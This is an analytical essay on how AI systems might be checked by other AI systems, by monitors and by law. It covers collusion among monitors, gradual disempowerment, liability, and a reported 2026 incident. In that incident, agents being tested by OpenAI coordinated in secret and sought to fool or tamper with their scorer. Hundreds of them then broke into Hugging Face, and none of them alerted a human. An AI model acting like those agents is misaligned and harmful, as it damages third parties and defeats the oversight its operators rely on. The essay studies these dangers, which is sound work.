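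Suppose aligned variants leave 20% of their resources for people, and monitors catch 80% of misaligned variants and take half of what each has. Misaligned variants then lose 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% on average, more than the 20% aligned variants give up, so they die out. But if some of the monitors are misaligned and never report other misaligned variants, detection falls as misalignment spreads. When half the population is misaligned, monitors catch only 40% and the expected loss falls to 20%. Above that share, misaligned variants take over. If monitors initially catch only 50%, misaligned variants take over once they exceed a fifth of the population.

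In this model the AI systems stop restraining one another, so people lose their share. If this spread gradually, developers would at least have time to notice. But if the whole population runs on the same AI model, a single flawed update could push it past the tipping point at once. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

Companies and governments may supply some of the necessary variety without meaning to. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of gradual AI-risk scenarios, expects Europe, the United States and China to go on regulating AI differently, and notes that early choices about training may leave traces in later systems. Some Chinese models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions, and Elon Musk has promoted his company's chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". But these differences mostly concern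 what models are willing to say. Two models that give different answers about politics could still miss the same flaw in a piece of software, especially if their developers trained them on much the same text.

One advantage of sameness is that engineers who find a fault in one copy can correct it in all of them, but this helps only if someone outside the copies finds the fault.

### When institutions no longer need people

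Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system plotted against them. States, firms and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers. Because people can withhold what they supply, this dependence works as a check, though nobody designed it as one.

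AI labour would weaken that check. A government that lived mainly on taxes on AI profits would have little reason to ensure that its citizens were represented. It could also use AI to influence their beliefs, making it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. AI systems might all do exactly what their operators asked, obey the law and respect one another, while the institutions that used them gradually stopped serving people.

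Mohseni's model measures how much an AI system must depend on people for them to stay as well off as they were before AI. A system that cares nothing for people will give up at most what it would lose by doing without them. Suppose AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, so that people need only a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. The system will leave them more than a fifth only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. Even then, a system with enough bargaining power may give them only what it takes to keep them working.

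Threats can make up for some lost dependence. If the system would lose only 10% of its output without people, but people could destroy another 15% in a conflict, it has 25% at stake, and they can still get their fifth of the output. But if output triples and people can do no more damage, the 15% becomes 5%, and they fall short. A system that neither needs people nor can be harmed by them will look after them only if it cares about them, which leaves them in the position of Hume's creatures.

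Mohseni gives examples from nature and farming. Cells usually need mitochondria for energy and other essential work, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

The weak point is Mohseni's unproven assumption that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable. Mohseni accepts that AI systems could keep depending on people if new tasks for people kept appearing. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that there may be well-paid jobs for most people even if AI is better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people would add something of value, which might not be enough to maintain their standard of living.

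Any leverage that remains may also belong to very few people. If several identical groups can supply what AI systems need, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. So ASML, which has no commercial rival, could bargain hard, but an office worker competing with millions of others could not.

### The comparison with oil states

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which it says earn most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' labour. It recommends passing a tax on AI before governments lose their reasons to do so. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse": anyone with capital could create wealth by renting AI workers, so rulers would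 have less reason to provide education, infrastructure or individual freedom.

Researchers disagree about how far oil causes authoritarian rule. Saudi Arabia and Oman have given their citizens free health care, free schooling and many government jobs, but little say in how they are ruled. The comparison with oil states therefore gives more support to the prediction that people would lose control than to the prediction that they would be poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and still is, which suggests that institutions can survive if they are strong before the money arrives, although Norway has continued to need its people's work and taxes.

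*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because they rule largely by threats, which do not work on autonomous AI systems, and because automation will leave them with more unemployed and disaffected citizens. A government that can't control its own machines is weaker, but its citizens gain no power over it or the machines. Citizens without work can't strike. They can still riot, but a riot is a smaller threat to a ruler whose guards are machines that obey him.

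### Whether anyone would stay in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, companies can keep adding computing power until those wages barely cover running costs, or governments can tax them. People with money would also still decide which cultural products succeed. On this view, it is also unclear why the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control when honest AI advisers could warn them.

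On this view, the more likely outcome is that a few people gain power over everyone else. The notes put the chance that all humans lose power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Most people own hardly any capital and would lose their leverage either way, but the difference affects who needs checking. If AI systems reliably obey their owners, the danger comes from the owners, and Mohseni agrees that the outcome then depends on how much those owners care about everyone else.

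Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues' argument reply that competition would force even the owners to give up control, because a company that lets AI make every decision will outgrow one that waits for its managers to decide. But a slower company can survive. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that keeps people in charge grows at 8% a year while the other grows at 10%. After 50 years, the slower company still has about 28% of their combined size. It would disappear only if its rival could use the lead to seize or destroy it, which is more plausible between armies than between companies under a working legal system.

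*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a version of the argument that its author found more convincing than expected. With about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, people might come to accept that AI systems sometimes pursue their own preferences, and might choose assistants that play down the risks. Those who objected would use AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy. The main reason given for thinking that people could respond in time is that all of this would happen in public over many years.

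Jedlička also complains that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of human influence leads to the next, but Jedlička finds nothing in their account that would counteract these losses. He expects organised conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also thinks that the European Union may cope with the disruption better than the United States, so people might not lose influence everywhere at once.

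His examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. American film and television writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on studios' use of AI, but the studios still needed their scripts. This kind of resistance is most effective before machines have taken over the work, so a slow loss of influence is dangerous if people don't resist until it harms them.

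*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for dealing with AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* warns that this power could shrink without anyone abolishing it. The essay expects a dominant agent to control the few questions it cares about and allow real freedom on the rest. Elections could then still decide most things, but never who owns the machines. Voters are in a much better position to settle that question while governments still need their taxes and their work.

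## The case for binding AI systems through human institutions and law

People already live among artificial agents far stronger than themselves, such as companies, and restrain them mainly by law. A company that cheats its customers has to answer to an independent court. Some philosophers and lawyers want to restrain AI systems in the same way, through rules that people make and enforce, instead of relying on the systems to restrain one another.

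### Moral agency or a transfer of liability

List thinks AI systems resemble companies more closely than they appear to. A company makes decisions through people, votes and paperwork, much as a program runs on chips, so he regards group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence with social hardware. If he is right, societies have centuries of practice holding artificial agents responsible.

People make up a company, but they usually only design an AI system and start it running, after which it may act with little human help. This difference affects who deserves blame. List compares the system's designers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is too lenient, because designers can test many versions of a system and release the safest, which parents cannot do with a child. List holds designers, owners, operators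 and regulators responsible for their own parts in a harm, but he thinks those parts may not add up to full responsibility for it.

A hospital's diagnostic system could pass every test, be used exactly as instructed, and still miss a tumour that any competent doctor would have seen. A doctor who missed it would be to blame, but perhaps nobody is to blame when the system does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines that learn or accept such gaps in responsibility, because the makers cannot predict what these machines will do. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses the makers, since they chose to sell something they could not predict, but he still thinks such gaps can occur.

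His remedy resembles his licensing scheme for companies. Regulators would allow an autonomous system into a high-stakes setting, such as medicine, finance or war, only if the system itself was fit to be held responsible or someone else took responsibility for what it did.

An AI system would be fit to be held responsible if it had moral judgement, access to information and control over its choices, the conditions that List sets for companies. Pettit calls such an agent "conversable", meaning that we can challenge it with reasons and it can answer with reasons. Companies manage this through ethics committees and compliance departments. Programmers could write moral constraints into an AI system's code or train it on thousands of situations paired with the right response. Written constraints are easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write morality down completely. Training copes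 better with unforeseen cases, such as a car that must either hit a child or swerve into a parked vehicle's mirror, but it leaves inspectors less sure of what the system will do.

Language models now give fluent reasons for their actions, but a stated reason may have had nothing to do with the choice, which makes fitness harder to judge. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models from several companies pursued a goal covertly. OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in 85% of follow-up questions. List supports fitting AI systems with a recorder like an aircraft's, so that investigators need not rely on a system's own account of what it did.

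Under List's alternative condition, a person or company accepts liability for the system. He suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they were not at fault, so they could not avoid paying by saying that "the algorithm did it". They would need assets or insurance to cover the damages. If a machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing £10 million of damage, its owner faces an expected cost of £10,000 a year. Halving that risk would save an expected £5,000 a year, so a safety measure that does this for £3,000 a year pays for itself.

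Liability is the more practical condition at present, since a court needs to know only whose system caused the harm. But it works poorly against the largest dangers. No owner or insurer could pay for a disaster that wrecked a whole economy, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt an owner, increasing them adds no deterrence.

Corporate personhood suggests how an AI system might one day pay its own debts, since a legal person can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. List would give this status to AI systems, as he would to companies, only if doing so served people or other beings that matter in themselves. In 2021 he suspected that it would not serve them while AI systems had limited autonomy.

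### A duty to refuse

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should place duties directly on AI agents. A human assistant told to forge an invoice may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent loyal only to its owner, which they call an "AI henchman", has neither reason to refuse. They want agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse illegal orders. This would restore a check on rulers that is lost when machines replace soldiers and clerks. Giving AI agents these duties would not require giving them rights. Programmers would not have to translate the law into code, because language models can read statutes.

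An agent could obey the law to avoid penalties or because it accepts the law's rules as standards. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) contrasts two traditions that explain human compliance in these ways. For the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, laws were a sovereign's commands backed by threats. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences for himself. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that people in a working legal system also take an "internal point of view", using the rules to judge their own and others' conduct.

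A machine built like Holmes's bad man would obey the law only when it expected to be caught breaking it, and it would look for loopholes. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. He expects it to find new tricks, some too complicated for people ever to notice. A machine with Hart's attitude would respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording.

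Nobody knows how to build that attitude reliably. According to Kolt, instructing an agent to follow the relevant law improves its behaviour in some tests. But models can often detect tests and behave differently during them, so good results do not show how they will behave in real use. The AI company Anthropic publishes a "constitution" to guide its model Claude, and the January 2026 version did not list obedience to law among its absolute limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every model's constitution could in principle be required to begin with the same special section, and Kolt suggests that the law could be that section.

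Law-following AI systems would also enforce bad laws. When El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits, an obedient AI system would have had no more reason to object than an obedient clerk. O'Keefe's proposal protects best against a ruler who breaks the law openly while courts still rule that he has broken it.

### Where existing law falls short

Much of the law is written for human beings. Negligence depends on what a "reasonable person" would have done, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Lawmakers could adapt these concepts to machines, for example by asking what a reasonable robot would do. They could also require developers to build agents that never do what would be illegal for a person. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI already use similar wording, referring to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

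Kolt gives the example of a founder who sets three AI agents to work unsupervised on a new company. One copies market data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and the third writes forecasts to impress investors. Between them they may break contracts, infringe patents and commit fraud. Yet the law does not recognise any of the agents as able to do wrong, and the founder may not know what they have done.

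Even perfect obedience would not prevent all harm, because acts that are harmless one at a time can do great damage together. A customer may lawfully move her savings out of a bank after hearing a rumour. If ten million AI assistants do this for their owners within the same second, a sound bank could fail before anyone has checked the rumour. Kolt acknowledges that human law has long had to deal with harm from companies and governments, whose abilities are superhuman. He describes the law's record as mixed, "to put it diplomatically".

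### Rights that give a machine something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider the possibility that some AI systems will want things that people do not want them to have. Such a system can expect people to switch it off or retrain it, and people can expect it to resist. Each side may then do best by disabling the other first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein would change these incentives by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over certain wrongs, as companies can. They think that giving AI systems only a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict.

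Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of seizing resources worth 100 to it, and loses everything if it fails. An attack is then worth 30. If the system has no rights and expects to get only 5 before people replace it, it will attack. If it instead has rights that let it earn and keep 4 a year, and it values each year's earnings at 90% of the previous year's, peaceful trade is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, so it does better by keeping the peace. But if it becomes strong enough to have a 50% chance of success, an attack is worth 50, and the same rights no longer deter it.

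The machine must also believe that people will keep their side of the bargain. A government that can cancel the machine's property rights at any time is like Charles II, who stopped paying his bankers when it suited him. This creates some tension with List's view that artificial agents should have rights only while those rights serve people, because a machine has less reason to rely on rights that people can easily withdraw.

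Kolt raises a different worry, that AI systems would use their rights to shape the law for their own ends, as companies have. A system with property could pay for lobbyists and lawyers, and it would never have to retire or divide its wealth among heirs. Limiting how much it could own would reduce this danger but would also give it less to lose by attacking humans. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore looks most useful while AI systems are strong enough to cause serious trouble but not strong enough to win a conflict with humans.

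### Public rules with penalties attached

Pierucci and colleagues assume that training will never guarantee what an AI agent wants, so they try to make breaking the rules unprofitable whatever it wants. They use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to a chosen result. If an agent's payoff from a set of actions a is u(a) and the institution imposes a penalty S(a), the agent is left with u(a) − S(a). An agent that gains 4 by breaking a rule and incurs a penalty of 5 ends up 1 worse off. When the penalty exceeds the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rules while the others comply, compliance is a Nash equilibrium.

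The rules are in a public file, called a manifest, that people and machines can read. Each rule specifies whom it governs, what they must or must not do, when it applies, and the "or else", which is the consequence of breaking it. Pierucci and colleagues take this scheme from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who hold that adding an "or else" turns a norm into a rule. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training gives an agent only norms, which it may override under pressure.

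One program, the Oracle, monitors the agents' recorded actions and messages for breaches, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalties. In a simple version, every agent is either active or suspended, so a minor breach brings the same punishment as running a cartel. A more graduated version moves an agent from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and lets it regain its standing through good behaviour. The institution logs every change for people to inspect.

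As with fines on companies, the penalty has to be larger if some breaches go unnoticed. The proof also covers only an agent that breaks the rules alone. A penalty of 5 that stops a lone seller from cheating would not stop two sellers who could gain 10 each by fixing prices together. The designers can raise the penalty, but first they have to know how much the sellers could gain by colluding.

That requirement weakens one of the main advantages that Pierucci and colleagues claim. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, too many to inspect for dangerous combinations, whereas a regulator could verify a single set of rules once and then watch each agent. But verifying the rules includes checking that the penalties exceed the possible gains, and those gains depend partly on what the agents can do in combination.

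A fine also deters only an agent that wants what the fine takes away. Suspension is more dependable, because an agent without access to its tools can do little harm whether or not it minds losing them. Suspension works only if the agent has no other way to act. The design is therefore better suited to a marketplace or a company's own network than to the open internet, because the operator controls every connection there. Pierucci and colleagues first tried the design on pricing agents in a simulated market.

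### A fourth power in society

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think lawmakers are wrong to treat advanced AI as just another product, platform or piece of infrastructure. They would count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. By their test, something is an actor, whether or not it has a mind, if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. A market fails the test because it coordinates people's decisions without making any of its own.

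Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues then ask which kinds of power each actor holds: control of resources, information, the stories people tell about events, recognised authority or physical force. AI is currently strongest in information and stories, but control of information can lead to the other kinds of power, for example when a model selects the evidence that ministers see or the targets that an army attacks. They want checks and balances among the four actors, with authority divided among several levels and centres of government, as in a federation.

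The comparison with Madison's constitution is imperfect. His branches could check one another because each had a will of its own and officials who gained by defending it, but many of the systems in *The Digital Gorilla* had neither. Amazon built a recruiting tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's", and then scrapped it. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades and abandoned it after a public outcry. In both cases the power seems to have belonged to the institution that could stop using the system.

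Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that AI gets its legitimacy from whoever delegates decisions to it. A minister can explain a mistake, apologise and promise to do better, but an algorithm can't, so people need inspectors, audits and a way to contest its decisions. Their account of AI as a separate power fits best where an institution has reorganised itself around an AI system and can no longer function without it.

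### Norms that nobody wrote down

No owner can give an agent instructions for every situation, and the law has gaps too. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield approaches this problem through a theory of law she developed with Weingast. *What Is Law?* (2012) extends the coordination problem in Weingast's account of constitutions to everyday life, where ordinary people do much of the enforcing by criticising wrongdoers or refusing to deal with them. Courts and legislatures help people condemn the same acts, provided their rulings are clear, stable and general.

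Hadfield concludes that AI agents need "normative competence", the ability to notice which acts a community penalises, work out why, and adjust. For example, an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer might receive a message from a local official asking it to drop one. It should respond differently if the supplier has refused to pay a court judgment than if the supplier opposed the official's re-election. Since rulings and attitudes change, the agent would have to consult current sources when it acts, and courts would have to publish decisions in a form that agents could use at the speed they operate.

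Law-abiding AI agents would also help to enforce the rules, by refusing to trade with those who break them. Otherwise, rule-breakers could trade with machines that deal with anyone. Suppose a firm that ignores court orders would lose 80% of its sales if all its customers were human. If machines that deal with anyone made three quarters of the purchases, it would lose only 20%.

An agent may learn what powerful people punish instead of what is wrong. In a town where the official always gets his way, the agent's safest course is to drop the supplier. Adam Smith thought that a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, not just receiving it, and judges herself as an impartial spectator would. To resist the official, an agent would need to judge itself in a similar way, and building an agent that does so is at least as hard as building one with Hart's internal point of view.

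### Punishing something that can copy itself

People credit the English judge Edward Thurlow with the remark that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". Software is even harder to punish. Kolt lists possible penalties, including confiscating an AI agent's assets, banning it from certain activities, and altering or destroying it. But destroying one copy is a small loss to a system that runs a thousand. Suppose each copy is worth 100 to the system, a breach gains it 10, and the authorities catch one breach in twenty. If they delete only the guilty copy, the expected loss is 5, which is less than the gain.

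Courts could respond by punishing the model instead of the copy. If one proven breach led to the deletion of all thousand copies, the expected loss would rise to 5,000. But this would also harm every hospital and business that used the model, so the authorities might hesitate. It would fail if copies survived on servers the authorities could not reach. Kolt adds that developers may not want to build in penalties that would cost them money, that people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and that the penalties people fear may not deter machines.

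Supporters of legal control can reply that the law is meant to deter an AI system's owners as well as the system itself. Courts can fine or imprison the owners, and the owners can decide whether to run the system at all, so threatening them works for as long as they remain in control of it.

### Hiding behind the machine

A 2017 report to the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make the robots responsible for damage they caused. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers wanted this to escape responsibility. His suspicion is reasonable, because a robot with little money could shield its owner from liability, just as a subsidiary with few assets shields a parent company.

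List answers that a company's legal personhood doesn't excuse its directors and managers, and that an AI system's wouldn't excuse the people who built, approved or operated it. That is true of their own wrongdoing, but it doesn't settle who pays the victims when nobody did wrong. Lawmakers can deal with this by requiring enough insurance to cover the possible harm, or by giving robots legal personhood without the limited liability that would shield their owners.

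### Enforcers who depend on what they police

External control of AI systems requires controllers who are independent of those systems. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a water-meter law that ChatGPT had written. Some American judges have used AI to research and draft their opinions. Kolt points out that an agent drafting a law and an agent judging cases under it might run on the same model and share its mistakes. A system that helped to write financial regulations could also make them more lenient for itself. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to the constitution that governs Claude.

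AI could also make enforcement too effective. Machines that caught every breach would stop people from openly defying unjust laws or quietly evading foolish ones, and whoever controlled the machines would have far more power than any police chief has now.

An institution can come to depend on an automated system without planning to. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, a system used by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no real way to contest the result, because the staff they dealt with relied on the system too. The department paused parts of the system after public criticism.

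One response is to have AI systems check other AI systems for breaches of the law. Developers already use models to test the safety of other models, but this brings back the risk that the checkers will share the faults of the models they check or collude with them. A regulator could reduce that risk by using models from companies it does not regulate and by keeping staff who can do the work without them. A regulator that could not work for a week without a company's model would find it very hard to withdraw that model's licence. Regular trials without the model would reveal such dependence in time to reduce it.

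## The points in dispute and the evidence from groups of AI agents

Arguments about whether AI systems could restrain one another have mostly relied on comparisons with firms and states, or on simple models. More direct evidence came in July 2026 from more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI had set to work separately. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and many of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. What they wrote and did is evidence about whether such groups acquire aims of their own and whether they follow rules that no one enforces. Researchers know much less about whether weaker agents can make a stronger one follow a rule.

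### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. In some tasks the flaw could not lead to the flag, so no honest method would succeed. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any of its models. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

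On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed other agents using the same internal service and posted a request for help there. Six hours later, 76 agents had written nearly 2,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

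Investigators from METR, which tests AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts. Most were extremely long, and the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack. METR warns that this model often adopted the outlook of the agents it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives.

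The agents were trying to get passing scores. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without using the flaws. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would examine a record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. About 95% of the agents in the later attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and having so many agents helped little when they all made the same mistake.

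Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held records that would show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, one of them found a way to extract data from the company's systems, and others soon copied the method. About 700 agents joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly took part.

### Leaders and dissenters

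One agent did much of the organising. It had inherited the notes of the agent that started the board when that agent's budget was running out. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had at some point received work that originated with this organiser. But it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. Its share of assignments had fallen from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

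The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim to be the "owner" of a shared file, call a "hold" on changes to it, or veto another agent's plan. In one case a file vanished and its owner did not respond. Another agent looked for a precedent, announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, and then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when an agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

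Hardly any agents refused to take part. METR describes one that stayed out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and another that kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent complied. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

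None of the agents alerted a human, and METR found only three to six in the whole set of transcripts that considered it. Some of these thought it was not their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and some raised their concerns with the board instead. If refusal by members is the most important check inside a group, this group had almost no internal check on what it did to outsiders. The case also supports part of Yudkowsky's fear that AI systems would cooperate with one another and leave people out. He expected them to cooperate by verifying one another's promises, but most of these agents shared what they had found without bargaining, and METR saw only a few explicit trades.

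### Whether the group had aims of its own

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
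| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The most common reasons are ones that a single agent with an impossible task might have had on its own. In this respect the agents resemble strikers, who share an aim and coordinate without forming a separate group agent. The 21 agents that wanted to help the others are harder to explain this way, as are those that risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

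One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances, then tried to put it off. Another urged it to "please honor commit". The first agent's reasoning shows it wavering and then deciding to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did. The plea closely resembles the rebuke that Sue, in Gilbert's example, is entitled to give Jack when he walks ahead of her. Gilbert might say that the agents had made a joint commitment, since one demanded that the other keep its promise and the other accepted that it was obliged to. A more cautious reading is that the models had learned from human writing how people talk about promises.

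The agents also thought that an agent that had already seen its flag by illegitimate means had little to lose from such a sacrifice, because they expected it to fail anyway. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run for the others after concluding that its own chance of success was probably close to zero. However, the agent that first proposed one of these risky experiments cancelled its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the danger to its task too great. Since OpenAI was not checking for cheating, the agents that gave up their runs may have forfeited a pass.

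OpenAI explains the behaviour mainly by habits the models learned in training. They had sometimes been rewarded for finding shortcuts, and they had learned to keep working on a task for a long time. OpenAI had also trained them to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this led them to collaborate through unofficial channels too. During one training run for the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. An individualist can therefore argue that the group formed so quickly because hundreds of agents arrived with much the same habits and problems, and needed only somewhere to write to one another.

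That explanation leaves out the group's later effect on its members. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that the conventions the agents had created together came to constrain them as if from outside. He distinguishes the message board, which only stored messages, from "the Board", the social order that grew up around it. The Board outlasted particular agents, and it gave agents different roles and reasons to act. He treats the agents' writing as a record of their stated reasons, which may not have caused their behaviour.

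Grinbaum does not call the Board a group agent in the full sense, because its membership kept changing, it had no unified procedure for reaching decisions, and nobody could hold it responsible. He places it somewhere between a corporate agent and a statistical aggregate. He also warns that talk of a rogue collective may draw attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents.

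The Board is an agent only in a thin sense under List's three conditions. Its shared notes represented the state of the work, its projects had goals, and agents acted on both. But a thermostat can meet those conditions too, and the Board lacked the standing procedures that Pettit requires. The holds and vetoes settled particular disputes, but nothing determined what the Board would have done if half the agents had wanted to call off the attack. French's distinction between a company's acts and its employees' private acts would also be hard to apply, because if one agent had broken into another company without telling the rest, no rule would have settled whether the break-in was the Board's act.

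The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can develop shared projects, and authority over one another, that nobody designed. It is only weak evidence that the group had an aim its members lacked, because nearly everything the group pursued would also have helped an individual agent pass its test. The best candidate for such an aim is accumulating tools and access for general use, which attracted 66 of the 100 recruits, but the tools and access could also have helped each recruit.

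To settle more, researchers could repeat the episode in a sealed environment and tell the agents, truthfully, that the scorer does not look for cheating. If the agents submitted their flags and stopped, the group had only been a means to their separate ends. If the group's projects kept growing, it would look much more like an agent with goals of its own, and the causal test of collective agency could measure how well a single goal predicted its behaviour. On 12 July, the eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had all stopped running, which was something like an experiment in removing the leaders. But a large fraction of the other agents stopped at about the same time, so we can't tell how much the leaders mattered. By the next day another agent had taken on much of the coordinating, which suggests that at least some of the roles could continue after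 the agents holding them stopped.

### When a written rule is enough

ExploitGym's instructions required the agents to use only the specified flaw and stated that any other approach would fail. The agents on the board understood this, discussed it at length and tried to get round the restriction. This does not prove that written rules fail to bind AI agents in general, because the transcripts come only from agents that used the board, at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched. Many of the others may have kept to the rules or never had a chance to break them.

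Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, compared written and enforced rules under controlled conditions. They had language models run firms in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Lin and colleagues had shown in 2024 that such agents could learn to divide markets between them, even though they were not told to collude and could not communicate directly.

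Dividing markets is tempting because it can raise each firm's profits. Suppose two firms can each sell two products, production costs nothing, and the price of each product is 100 minus the number of units on the market. If both firms compete in both products, each firm makes about 33 units of each product, the price is about 33, and each firm earns about 2,222 a round. If each firm instead makes 50 units of a different product, the price is 50 and each earns 2,500. A firm could gain another 625 in one round by entering the other's market, but the other would probably retaliate, so the arrangement can last. Customers pay 50% more than they would under competition. To make the division unprofitable, a regulator would have to impose an expected penalty of more than 278 a round on each firm.

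The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agents faced only market incentives. In the second, their instructions also included a fixed ban on collusion. In the third, the Oracle and Controller programs of the Institutional AI design enforced a public rulebook without altering the agents' decisions about what to produce. The researchers carried out 90 runs under each condition, using six pairs of firms. In three pairs both firms used the same model, and in the other three they used different ones.

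Each run received a tier based on how far the firms had specialised and how concentrated the markets had become. The average tier was 3.1 without rules and 1.8 with enforced rules, a difference of 1.28 times the typical spread of the grades, which is large by the usual standards of social science. Severe collusion occurred in half the runs without rules (about 45) and 5.6% of the runs with enforced rules (about five). The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

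Chance cannot explain a difference of that size, but the study's design limits what we can conclude from it. The researchers tested only six pairs of models, and they were testing their own system. Their monitor looked for collusion in market outcomes, which were also their measure of success, so agents that found a less visible way to keep prices high might have passed both tests. The agents under enforcement also had more information than those under the ban, because they could see the rulebook and its penalties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the incentives and this public information together, so we can't tell how much the penalties alone contributed. A better-worded ban might also have worked better.

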